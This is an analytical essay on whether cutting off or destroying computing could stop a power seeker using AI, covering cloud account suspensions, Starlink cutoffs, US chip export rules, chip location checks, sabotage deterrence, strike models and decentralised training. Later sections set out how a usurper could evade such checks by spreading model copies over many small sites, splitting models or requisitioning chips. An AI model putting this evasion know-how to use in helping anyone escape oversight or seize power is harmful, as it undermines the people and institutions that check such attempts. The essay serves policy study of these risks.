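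Microsoft needed those weeks partly because it does not read its customers' content in this kind of investigation. It worked from financial statements, emails and other business records. Smith thanked The Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not access. A provider can close an account in minutes, but it may need an outsider to tell it which account to close.

Microsoft acted much faster against Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner 49.13 per cent owned by the Russian company Rosneft. The European Union sanctioned Nayara on 18 July 2025, and Microsoft suspended its services to the company within ten days. Nayara complained that the suspension was abrupt and that it could not reach its own data, although it had paid for its licences in full, according to PTI's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court* (2025). Staff lost Outlook email and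 Teams, and the company turned to an Indian provider, Rediff, as a stopgap, according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft Suspends Services to Russia-Backed Nayara, Firm Turns to India's Rediff*.

Nayara also sued, and the Delhi High Court issued notice to Microsoft on 28 July. WorldECR (2025) relays the company's account that service returned two days later, before the hearing. Nayara then withdrew its petition, as Thyagarajan reports in *Nayara Energy withdraws plea against Microsoft after services restored*.

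Nayara's refinery stayed open after the company lost its email and office software. It cut output, but Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) attributes this to a shortage of storage and to shipowners who wanted to end their contracts after the sanctions. The same suspension would have done far more harm to a government that had replaced its clerks and police with rented AI, though that government would also have had more influence over the court.

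### Starlink in Ukraine

Ukraine's army relies heavily on Starlink, the satellite internet service run by Elon Musk's company SpaceX. In September 2022 Musk refused to extend coverage to Crimea, where Ukraine wanted to attack the Russian fleet with naval drones. Reuters reported in 2025 that in the same month he also ordered engineers to cut coverage over parts of southern Ukraine during a Ukrainian counteroffensive, and that troops suddenly lost contact with their drones. SpaceX called the report inaccurate.

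Russian troops had been using Starlink terminals that they obtained through middlemen. After drawing up a list of approved terminals, SpaceX and Ukraine's defence ministry blocked the rest in February 2026. Many Russian units lost their connections within days, and some Ukrainians who had not yet registered also lost theirs.

These cases come closest to what a power seeker with remotely controlled robots would face, because the soldiers needed the link during the fighting and had little or no time to arrange another. But a head of state at home usually has state-controlled fibre and mobile networks, so losing a satellite service would matter most to an outside group, or to a ruler fighting where those networks don't reach.

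### The American rule of November 2026

American export controls have kept the most advanced chips from Chinese buyers since 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent them abroad. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) advised in 2009 and 2014 that selling computing over the cloud was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), from the law firm Wiley.

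A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 largely closes this route. BIS (2026) says in its press release that the rule is meant to prevent companies from getting around the limits on physical shipments by using data centers in third countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data center that supplies "significant" computing to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The rule also covers chips already outside the United States if an operator later transfers them to such a use. Data centers that were already serving these customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

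"Significant" means a total processing performance above 12 million, a score calculated by multiplying a chip's arithmetic speed by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. An H100 scores about 16,000 and a GB300 about 60,000, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s or 200 GB300s. At NVIDIA's reported rate, 200 GB300s can run about 11,500 coding agents. The rule should therefore hurt companies that train large models but still leave enough rented computing for the force of 10,000 agents in the earlier example.

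Moonshot, the Beijing company that develops the Kimi models, shows how customers react. Early in November it was looking for NVIDIA chips to rent in Europe (Hess, 2026, *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*). NVIDIA was meanwhile tightening its own limits, and had set its cloud partners a quota of 51 per cent non-Chinese business (Downing, 2026, *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*). In the week of the rule, Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal for chips in Indonesia (The Information, *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*), without any official having to disconnect anything.

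Losing rented chips abroad could slow Moonshot's work on new models, but it would not stop the company from running its existing ones. Many power seekers would only need to run existing models.

Moonshot may also have other sources of computing. Stan (2026), in *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*, describes documents, first reported by Bloomberg, in which the company agreed to rent 32 servers with chips that the United States bans from China. Such servers usually hold eight chips each, so the deal would cover about 256 chips, which is also more than enough to run 10,000 agents. Moonshot disputes the documents.

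### Chips that report their location or can be switched off

The American government has trouble keeping track of chips after they leave the country. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The figure is very uncertain because investigators only know about the smuggling they have detected. But even a thousandth of that number, about 450 chips, could run a sizeable force of agents.

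Tavenner interviews Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), who has studied five ways to check a chip's location. He and his colleagues found that only physical inspection and ping-based verification are accurate, secure, repeatable and possible to verify. In ping-based verification, a trusted server sends the chip a signal and measures how long the reply takes. Signals travel about 200 km through optical fibre in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 2 milliseconds, the chip is within about 200 km of the server. Network delays make a chip look farther away than it is, so the method is better at confirming that a chip is near a given server than at finding a missing one.

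The CSET researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than pings did. Feldgoise still thinks that pings have serious limitations and that inspectors should follow up on what the pings reveal.

Location checks could expose a ruler or an outside group using smuggled chips. They would do little against a president or an AI company whose chips are where the exporter sent them, because the checks don't show what a chip is computing or who is using it.

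The Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025, would require location checks on exported AI chips. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who has no legal training, writes that the version a House committee passed in March 2026 gives the Commerce Department a year to impose the checks and lets it choose between several methods, including periodic audits. Rehman objects that audits need to be random or at very short notice to catch anyone. The objection is sound, and nuclear inspectors already carry out random and short-notice inspections.

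The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, recalled in an interview that NVIDIA's people had told him they could of course track chips, as relayed in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). NVIDIA's people put nothing in writing, and the company did not confirm his account.

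The act may soon become law. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Senator Banks's office, 2026) reported that it would probably join two other chip bills in the defence bill that Congress passes every year. Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott signalled his support on 3 December, according to *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed. Congress has yet to vote on the final text.

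Remote disabling is much further off. China's internet regulator accused NVIDIA in 2025 of building kill switches into its chips. NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* denied this and argued that its chips should never have kill switches, partly because hospitals and air-traffic systems also use the chips. Heise's *Nvidia's response to China* quotes NVIDIA calling a kill switch an "open invitation for disaster". The Chip Security Act would not change this. The Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the act, quotes a clause saying that the act may not be read as requiring a kill switch.

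A switch-off command would also have to reach the chip, and a power seeker who expected one could disconnect the data center from outside networks. Some researchers have proposed chips that need a new digital licence every few weeks and stop working without it, so that disconnecting them would not keep them running. But the chips already in use lack this feature and will keep working for years.

### Who is exposed

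Most heads of state govern countries with little AI computing power, because the United States and China together hold more than four-fifths of what chipmakers have sold since 2022. A ruler elsewhere who relied on a frontier model would usually need the consent of an American or Chinese company and its government. An American president is much less vulnerable to a cutoff by foreign hosts, but American providers could still refuse to serve him, as Anthropic partly did in its dispute with the Department of War.

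The leaders of an AI company may also rent their computing from a cloud company. Anthropic trains and runs models in Amazon's data centers, and OpenAI rents from Microsoft and Oracle. The cloud company's managers could cut off a tenant they believed to be plotting a coup, and they know which machines it uses. But they would need evidence they are unlikely to have, and they would be acting against one of their largest customers, perhaps one they have invested in. A company that owns its data centers, as Google does, has no landlord that could cut it off.

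An outside group that rents computing is the easiest to cut off, because no provider would depend on its revenue or fear a lawsuit from it. It can avoid being cut off by looking like any other customer, and Microsoft's experience with Unit 8200 suggests that this can work for some time even when the customer is well known.

### Ways of reducing the dependence

Owning computers at home gives a ruler the most complete protection against a foreign cutoff, and it may be cheap. By the earlier estimates for mass surveillance, reading the messages of 10 million people would take about 2,300 accelerators and less than 5 MW, or as few as 53 recent NVIDIA chips. A government could buy these years in advance as part of an ordinary national AI programme. If it also had a suitable model's weights, foreigners could only withhold new chips, parts and updates, and the existing machines would fail only gradually.

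Exporting governments can make this harder if they act before the purchase. The November rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts qualifying American-owned companies there. Renting from an American company in those countries will often be easier than owning chips. A ruler could occupy the company's local data center, though the company might first lock the machines from abroad.

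Using several providers protects a customer against one company's decision, as Unit 8200's reported plan to move to Amazon suggests. It gives much less protection against sanctions. The three largest cloud companies, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are all American, so one order from Washington could bind them all at once. A ruler could turn to Chinese providers, but they are short of advanced chips, and Beijing would gain the same power to cut him off.

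An AI developer cannot refuse service to a tenant who runs its open-weight model on rented machines. The tenant can also move the model from one provider to another, but still needs machines to run it on.

Nayara's leverage over Microsoft got its service restored within two days. Microsoft has staff, customers and property in India, and an Indian court could have made it expensive to keep refusing service. A head of state can go further than a litigant by threatening the provider's employees or its right to do business. Such pressure works best in a big market, because a provider with little business in a small country could leave, particularly if its own government would punish it for staying.

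### When the provider or the host takes the power seeker's side

Premise 3 depends on whoever can cut off the AI opposing the power seeker, but a host state may prefer a friendly usurper to a hostile elected government. A ruler with a reliable ally might choose to keep the AI abroad, where judges, police and disobedient technicians at home can't reach it. Opponents would have to persuade the host to close the site or else attack a foreign country. Providers may also help the usurper by staying neutral and continuing to serve whoever controls the government until a court orders them to stop.

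The power seekers' opponents rent computing too. Courts, newspapers, opposition parties and much of the civil service keep their files and email with the same few cloud companies. A president who controlled sanctions and export licences could try to make those companies stop serving foreign governments that opposed his takeover. The leaders of a company that both builds frontier models and rents out data centers could cut off a rival developer whose AI might otherwise help stop them.

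Chips with a remote off-switch would increase this danger. Whoever controlled the switch could begin a coup by disabling everyone else's chips and leaving their own running. A president who controlled the agency in charge would be well placed to do this. Congress could require several independent bodies to approve each shutdown, but a government trying to stop a coup would then need their approval too, and might have only hours to get it.

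## How far destroying computing sets an AI developer back

According to the second half of premise 4, a power seeker who loses computing can't restore or replace it in time. Repairing a single site can take from hours to years, but a developer with many sites can also build new ones or take over machines used for other work. Most of the research on how far such losses set a developer back concerns states racing each other to build better AI. Much of it responds to a 2025 proposal that those states deter each other by threatening sabotage.

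### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, proposed MAIM in March 2025 with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. Their paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*, is about AI that is vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual work. They argue that a state with sole control of such AI might develop new weapons so quickly that it could dominate all others, including nuclear powers, and that every country would be in danger if the state lost control of the AI. Rivals therefore have a strong reason to sabotage the project before it succeeds, whatever its owner promises. A state that expects sabotage should decide not to race ahead.

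The proposal relies on sabotage being relatively easy, and *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) gives several reasons to think it is. Frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centers too large and hot to bury easily. Most AI companies have lax security. Powerful states could also block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A developer that tried to protect itself against all of this would fall behind its competitors.

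Saboteurs would escalate in steps. States already spy on each other's AI projects, and the next steps are covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centers, and then wider hostilities that threaten things unrelated to AI. Starting with the milder steps gives the other side a chance to back down. The clearest trigger for acting that Hendrycks and his co-authors propose is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human researchers.

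MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence in that the saboteur acts first, disabling a project because of what it might become instead of threatening to retaliate after an attack. Public arguments for MAIM have sometimes blurred this difference. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* says that a rival's destabilising project "will provoke retaliation", but Hendrycks and Khoja describe MAIM as preemption and compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

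### A model of strikes on AI computing

In 2026 a researcher modelled how long physical strikes on computing, the most escalatory option, would delay the United States or China in reaching two milestones: AI that surpasses the best human AI researchers, and superintelligence. The model does not cover less escalatory measures.

Each milestone corresponds to an amount of "effective compute", which accounts for both better algorithms and more chips. If a new algorithm halves the arithmetic that a task needs, it doubles the effective compute of every existing chip. The model uses projections of chip supply and software progress from forecasters at the AI Futures Project, and divides the chips among countries and sites using Epoch AI's data. China's share is 9 per cent by the time of the strikes. The modeller then removes some of a country's computing and compares the new timetable with the old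 one.

Destroying 50 to 90 per cent of a country's existing computing barely changes either date. Strikes on the chip supply chain cause a peak delay nearly ten times as long. There are at most about ten advanced chip factories and packaging plants, and losing them would probably remove over 90 per cent of future computing for years. But these strikes work best before anyone has clear evidence that a rival is close to superintelligence, because by the time that evidence appears, the rival has already installed most of the chips it needs.

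Attacking data centers and factories together doesn't raise the peak delay much, but the attack stays effective for longer. In the most severe scenario, the attacker destroys 90 per cent of a country's computing, then 90 per cent of whatever comes online each month. This slows development considerably more, and it amounts to an open-ended war.

The modeller estimates an overall delay of roughly one to five years. In the scenarios where the attack came in the last year before superintelligence, the delay was never more than three years. Even a delay of that length would require hitting several dozen sites, many of which have several buildings or grid connections that might have to be hit separately. Such an attack would be much harder for China than for the United States, because China would have more targets to destroy and its forces would be less able to reach them.

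These results assume that the victim's construction stays on schedule after the strikes. Investors and insurers would probably avoid data centers that a foreign air force had just shown it could destroy, and Amazon's slow return to the Gulf in 2026 is slight evidence of this. But a government that considered AI vital could pay for the construction itself, and the model describes that case.

### Why new computing outgrows the loss

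Losing 90 per cent of its existing computing matters little to a developer that is still growing. Suppose a developer has 100 units of computing and doubles its stock every year, installing 100 new units in the first year, 200 in the second and 400 in the third. If an attack destroys 90 units at the start but doesn't affect deliveries, the developer has 110 units after one year instead of 200, and 710 after three years instead of 800. The shortfall stays at 90 units but becomes a smaller share of the total each year.

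The table extends the example to attacks on deliveries, assuming that chips arrive smoothly and nobody rebuilds the factories.

| Stock the developer needs | Time without an attack | Delay if 90% of existing computing is lost | Delay if 90% of deliveries are lost | Delay if both are lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 units | 2 months | 10 months | 10 months | 3.3 years |
| 200 units | 1 year | 6 months | 2.5 years | 3.3 years |
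| 400 units | 2 years | 4 months | 3 years | 3.3 years |
| 800 units | 3 years | 2 months | 3.1 years | 3.3 years |

Attacking a developer's existing machines does the most damage when it has nearly enough of them, while attacking deliveries does more when it still needs many times what it has. If an attacker cuts both to a tenth, the developer will have a tenth of the computing it would otherwise have had at every later date, so the delay is the time its stock would have taken to grow tenfold.

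Software progress shortens that time. If better algorithms every year tripled the work each chip could do, effective compute would grow sixfold a year and the delay in the last column would fall to 1.3 years. The true delay would probably be longer, because researchers would have less computing with which to find better algorithms. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* similarly treats a tenfold advantage in computing as worth a lead of one or two years.

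### Giving one developer everything that is left

A government can also make up for lost chips by requisitioning other people's. In the strike model, the government gives the leading AI company nine-tenths of the country's surviving computing and nine-tenths of everything built later. The company stops serving customers and uses all its computing for research. This nearly cancels out the setback from a combined attack on data centers and factories.

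Suppose the leading company in the example above normally has a quarter of the country's computing, or 25 of the 100 units. An attack on existing machines leaves it with 2.5. Requisition raises that to 9 and gives the company nine-tenths of new deliveries instead of a quarter. In less than four months, the company has more computing than it would have had without the attack. If the attack also stops 90 per cent of deliveries, the company stays behind, but requisition reduces its delay from 3.3 years to about 1.5.

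A weak attack could therefore help its target. The modeller suggests that if China blockaded Taiwan, which makes most of the best chips, a frightened US government might give the leading American company more computing than it had before. The government would take the machines from other companies and users, who would bear the loss.

### Detection, credibility and escalation

To use Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a state has to know how close its rivals are to superintelligence, which is harder than finding their largest data centers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) predicts that governments could locate large data centers within days or weeks, though it assumes that they cooperate with inspectors and can demand sales records.

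Working out what the AI systems can do is harder. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, observe that nothing in AI development is as unmistakable as a missile launch. A state could approach superintelligence in many steps, each too small to justify an attack. In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM*, David Abecassis, speaking only for himself, adds that developers can't reliably predict the abilities of their own next model, and that a model can improve considerably after training. Foreign spies would know even less. Abecassis also finds the proposal circular, because the threat of sabotage is supposed to make rivals accept inspections, but without inspections a state may not know when to carry out the threat.

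Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put the time from an intelligence recursion to superintelligence at months to years, which leaves time to act. They also think a threat can work without a precise trigger. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. But a vague threat is easier to misread when the trigger is a new model that is somewhat better at research, because that looks like ordinary business, while everyone would recognise the loss of a power grid as an attack.

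Attackers may also be unable to carry out the threat. Michael Mazarr, of the research institute RAND, writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. His count of targets is higher than the strike model's, but even several dozen well-defended sites would be hard to hit. The victim can also threaten to retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney note that under the American nuclear posture review of 2018, a damaging enough cyberattack might bring a nuclear response. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to a nuclear response.

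Deterrence by denial convinces a rival that its project will fail, while deterrence by punishment convinces it that it will end up worse off even if the project succeeds. In the essay for MIRI, Abecassis argues that sabotage that only slows a project isn't denial, and that a delay is a weak punishment for a state that expects to win lasting dominance. Abecassis concludes that to deter such a state, the saboteur would probably have to threaten things unrelated to AI, which is much more dangerous. In the tabletop exercises that Abecassis has seen, the American and Chinese players regularly slowed each other's projects through sabotage but never stopped them. The strike model produced similar results.

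Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined rival. The rival would have to spend money on protection, and if it ignored repeated warnings, other states would learn how aggressive it was. This is a reasonable defence of MAIM as a way to slow a race, but premise 4 requires the stronger claim that the victim can't recover.

Mazarr worries most about escalation. If each side has promised to attack at a moment that neither can identify, each will watch the other with what he and two RAND colleagues call "an intensity verging on paranoia", and a mistake could start a war. Hendrycks and Khoja blame this danger on the race to superintelligence and say that agreed steps and inspections would reduce it. They are right that states would be nervous even without MAIM, but an open commitment to strike gives each side a new reason to fear a surprise attack, at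 least until the inspections exist.

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney estimates how likely China is to sabotage American AI and make the United States back down, assuming the United States is in the lead. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China will expect American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If it does, he gives a 60 per cent chance that China will respond with sabotage that delays American AI by at least six months, and if that happens, a 60 per cent chance that the United States will back down. The chance of all three is therefore about 25 per cent. The estimates are personal judgements, but they show that an argument with three fairly plausible steps can still be more likely wrong than right.

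### Which power seekers can rebuild

In the strike model, the victim is a state that can keep building and can take over private machines. A company openly at odds with its own government can do neither. Its suppliers will probably stop delivering, it has no right to a competitor's chips, and the police can occupy any new site. If such a company loses 90 per cent of its computing, new deliveries will not replace what it lost. But if its algorithms became three times as efficient each year, after about two years the remaining tenth would do as much work as all the original machines did before the loss, provided the company's leaders were still free to use it.

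Destroying data centers could instead help the plotters if their government doesn't know about the plot. Suppose a foreign state discovers that an American company's leaders are planning a coup, and destroys some of the company's data centers without convincing the US government that the plot is real. The government would probably treat this as an attack on the country and help the company rebuild. It might even give the company its rivals' machines, as in the strike model, which would leave the plotters with most of the nation's computing.

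A head of state can order both rebuilding and requisition, but how much this achieves depends on the country. An American president would have most of the world's AI chips within reach. The courts might rule against a seizure, but a president in the middle of a coup may ignore them. The owners could also resist by locking or wiping their machines, a possibility the model doesn't include. A ruler whose country can't import advanced chips could still requisition the ones already there, but would struggle to replace any that an attack destroyed.

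An outside group has no legal power to requisition anything, but it has much less to replace. A few racks bought or rented under another name could restore everything it had.

### A delay to future AI and a gap in present AI

The model measures how much later a country develops an AI system that doesn't exist yet. A power seeker who is using AI to run a coup needs a finished AI system and enough machines to run it that week. The same attack can therefore affect a coup very differently from a development program.

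For a coup, the minimum compute it requires matters more than how fast the country's compute grows. In the numerical example, losing 90 of 100 units delayed the country's reaching 800 by only two months, but the country needed 11 months to get back to 100. A president who needed at least 50 units to control an army of robots would have too few for almost six months, while one who needed a single unit for planning and propaganda could continue with the ten that survived.

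Strikes on chip factories caused the longest delays in the model, but they would do nothing to stop a coup in progress, because the plotters' chips are already installed. They would matter later, if the plotters won power and needed to add machines or replace worn-out ones. Requisitioning other people's chips is more useful to plotters than the model implies, because moving a trained AI to different chips is usually much easier than moving a large training run.

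A delay also does more to stop a coup than to stop a state in an AI race. A state that loses two years on the way to superintelligence can resume afterwards, with the same scientists and the same goal. But a coup depends on officers and officials believing that it will succeed. If the plotters' machines stop for a month while everyone is choosing sides, the officers may change their minds and the police may arrest the leaders, and restoring the computing wouldn't reverse that.

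Once a ruler is secure, the passage of time again helps the ruler. A single attack might weaken surveillance for some months, until new or requisitioned machines replaced the lost ones. Opponents would have to start an uprising during those months or keep attacking, as in the model's most severe scenario. Eventually the ruler might not need large sites at all. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) predicts that more efficient algorithms, better hardware and training spread over many places will eventually make it possible to go beyond today's frontier without big data centers.

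### Foreign attackers and their reasons

MAIM gives foreign governments a motive to attack a usurper's data centers only if they feel threatened themselves. A president who used ordinary AI agents to cancel elections would alarm other countries much less than one who was close to superintelligence. Even if the usurper were developing superintelligence, foreign governments might accept a promise to slow down, which would protect them from the AI but leave the usurper in office.

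American policies intended for foreign enemies could make intervention even harder. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls the lack of a clear strategy for deterring attacks on American AI a significant gap, and recommends credible commitments to respond with measures such as sanctions. Two RAND proposals would prepare the United States to withstand attacks. Mazarr suggests dispersing, concealing and defending parts of the AI system and building in spare capacity. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends making the system more resilient. These measures make sense against a foreign surprise attack and could make one less likely, but they would equally protect the data centers of a president who refused to leave office.

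## Spreading AI over many sites

Premise 2 is that the AI sits in a few large places that are easy to find. A power seeker's most direct response is to spread it over many sites, as Mazarr recommends for protecting American AI. How well this works depends on what is spread. Running complete copies of a model at many sites is easy, but dividing one copy between sites makes the model slow. Training a new model across sites takes extra computing, and training runs that rely on the public internet are still far smaller than frontier runs.

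### Complete copies at many sites

If every site holds the whole model, each can answer requests on its own. The sites exchange only text, such as instructions and finished work. Commercial AI services already run copies of a model in many data centers and send each request to one with spare capacity.

The smallest such site is a single server with enough memory to hold the model. Kimi K2.6's weights take up 500 GB, and a server with eight GB300-generation chips has more than 2,000 GB of memory. Running 10,000 coding agents takes 174 chips, which would fill 22 of these servers. A power seeker could put each server in a different building. Each would draw about 16 kW, roughly as much as two home car chargers, and the text its agents write would use less than 1 megabit per second of the building's internet connection.

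Separate servers would probably run fewer agents per chip than a full rack because they would work in smaller batches. If that halved their output, 44 servers, each in its own building, could still do the job, and closing one building would shut down about 2 per cent of the agents.

Bigger tasks are harder to hide this way. If a state spread the 70,000 accelerators from the surveillance example over 44 sites, each site would still hold about 1,600 and draw more than 3 MW.

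### One copy split between sites

Some groups have no machine large enough for the whole model, so they split it across several. A language model has dozens of layers, and each layer transforms a list of numbers and passes the result to the next. In pipeline parallelism, each machine holds a block of layers and sends its results to the machine with the next block.

A model split across sites needs to send little data between them for each token. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 72 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) whose layers pass on 8,192 numbers per token. At 16 bits each, these total 131 kilobits, which a connection with an upload speed of 110 megabits per second can send in 1.2 milliseconds.

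Delay is the real limit. Because a model writes one token at a time, each token has to pass through every machine before the next can start:

tokens per second = 1 ÷ (number of stages × delay per hop + computing time per token)

Suppose eight sites each hold one stage of a model, and each hop between sites takes 50 milliseconds, including the last hop, which returns the finished token to the first site. Each token then takes 400 milliseconds of hops. If computing adds 20 milliseconds in all, the model produces about 2.4 tokens per second, and an answer of 1,000 tokens takes seven minutes. In one building, with almost no delay between stages, the same machines would produce 50 tokens per second and finish in 20 seconds. Faster chips would barely help the split copy, because computing takes only 20 of the 420 milliseconds per token, but moving the sites close enough together to cut each hop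 to 5 milliseconds would allow about 17 tokens per second.

The group can recover much of the lost output by working on many requests at once. While one token is travelling, each machine can process tokens from other requests. Handling about 21 times as many requests at once would restore the original total output, if the machines have enough memory. Reading also slows down less than writing because all the tokens in a document can travel together. A split copy could therefore sort intercepted messages fairly well, but it would be far too slow to steer a robot in a fight.

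Splitting a copy also makes it more fragile. If each of the eight sites works 95 per cent of the time and they fail independently, all eight are working only 66 per cent of the time. Eight complete copies with the same failure rate would average 95 per cent of their full output. Unless another machine holds the same layers, an opponent can stop the split copy by closing any one site, which makes splitting a worse defence against attack than keeping everything in one building.

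Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) describes two distributed inference projects by the company Prime Intellect. SYNTHETIC-2 used pipeline parallelism to generate training data. INTELLECT-2 used more than 800 nodes (separate machines or groups of machines) to write practice answers for a 32-billion-parameter model, which Prime Intellect then trained on the results. *RL Post-Training on Macs*, by another company, Pluralis, describes a similar project that used 14 Macs in four countries. The Macs ran an 8.3-billion-parameter model, and a single NVIDIA B200 chip overseas trained it on their output. The model's score on biomedical research questions rose from 29 to 63 per cent. In all these projects nobody was waiting for a particular answer, so a slow machine did little harm.

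### Training across sites

In ordinary training, several groups of chips each hold a copy of the model and process different data. Each group works out how the parameters should change, and all the groups average their results before taking the next step. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains that the chips must exchange updates several times a second. Home internet connections are far too slow for this. Epoch AI calculates that at 60 megabits per second, each exchange for a model with 671 billion parameters would take eight days, and the whole training run would take 5,000 years.

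DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication, is a method from Google DeepMind that lets sites communicate much less often. Every site starts with the same weights and trains alone for a number of steps. It then reports how far its weights have moved:

reported change = starting weights − weights after training alone

The system averages these reports and updates the shared model:

new shared weights = old shared weights − step size × average reported change

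DiLoCo also carries over some of the movement from earlier rounds, which improves the result. The sites then start again from the new weights. They can train alone for up to 500 steps with only a small loss of quality, which cuts communication by a factor of 500.

Spreading training over many sites makes it less efficient, because each site's copy of the model drifts from the others while it trains alone, and averaging their separate changes doesn't quite give the change they would have made together. Epoch AI reports that going from one site to eight is equivalent to cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5, and that, on a naive extrapolation, 10,000 sites would need six times as much compute as a single site. At eight sites, a training run the size of Grok 4's would need about 170 MW for 100 days instead of 115 MW.

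Developers can also shrink each message by rounding the numbers to fewer bits, or by sending only the largest changes and saving the rest for a later round. Lidin and colleagues did both, sending 64 of every 4,096 changes at two bits each, which made the messages more than 146 times smaller.

The original DiLoCo makes every site wait for the slowest. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) removed this wait in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*. A central coordinator merges the updates that have arrived, gives more weight to sites that have processed more data, and leaves out any site that is offline. The Google team simulated 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year. When the chips were split into eight independent groups, the system did useful work 88 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent for a conventional set-up that can keep running without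 its broken chips.

The loss of quality may also be smaller than Epoch AI's figure suggests. In the Google team's tests on models of up to 9 billion parameters, training split across eight groups matched conventional training on standard benchmarks. However, these models are small, and such benchmarks can miss a modest loss. Google's announcement, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), reports average scores of 64.1 per cent for the new method and 64.4 per cent for the conventional one. It also estimates, from simulation, that the new method reduces the bandwidth needed between eight data centers from 198 to 0.84 gigabits per second.

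Google's system kept training when whole groups of chips dropped out, and added them back when they returned. If an opponent destroyed one of a power seeker's eight equal sites, the training run would probably continue at seven-eighths of its speed. The coordinator is an obvious weak point, but it runs on ordinary processors, so the power seeker could keep a spare elsewhere. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* loosens the requirement for sites to synchronise exactly, which slow or failed sites can disrupt, and tests this on models of up to about a billion parameters.

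### The largest training runs so far

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes large companies that link their own clusters, as NVIDIA and Google have done, from communities that pool machines over the internet. The main training runs over the internet include INTELLECT-1, by Prime Intellect, and Covenant-72B, which anyone with suitable hardware could join.

| Run | Parameters | Sites | Connection | Reported efficiency |
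|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's Nemotron-4 | 340 billion | Two data centers 1,000 km apart, about 3,000 GPUs in all | Long-distance link between data centers | Over 96% of single-site speed |
| Google's Decoupled DiLoCo test | 12 billion | Four US regions | 2 to 5 gigabits per second | Over 20 times as fast as conventional synchronisation |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | Up to 20 contributors at once, each with at least eight B200s | 500 megabits per second down, 110 up | Computing 94.5% of the time |
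| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | Up to 14 nodes, 112 H100s in all | Public internet | Computing 82.1% of the time |

NVIDIA used ordinary synchronised training, so its result shows that a distance of 1,000 km barely matters if the link is fast enough. The percentages for the two internet runs cover only the time lost to waiting, not any learning lost because the contributors trained separately.

Contributors to a training run don't need data center hardware. In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) split an 8.6-billion-parameter model across machines connected over the internet and trained it for 40 days. Most of the 330 contributing nodes were consumer graphics cards, and nodes joined and left throughout.

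Training runs over the internet are still tiny by frontier standards. Covenant-72B performs about as well as LLaMA-2-70B, a model Meta released in 2023. By a common rule of thumb (six operations per parameter per token), its training took roughly 5 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, a thousandth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. Epoch AI had found the same thousandfold gap at the end of 2025.

The gap between decentralised and frontier training runs could narrow. Epoch AI finds that decentralised runs have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, against fivefold for frontier models, and would catch up in about five and a half years if both trends held. It doubts that the trends will hold, because decentralised networks have to find so many machines. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project ever, could at its peak have trained a model with 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations in 100 days,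 which is similar to GPT-4 but only 4 per cent of Grok 4. Bitcoin's network, a more generous comparison, represents about $30 billion of equipment, and the same money spent on AI chips could support a frontier run. Epoch AI concludes that bandwidth probably won't stop decentralised training from growing, but that decentralised training won't reach the frontier this decade.

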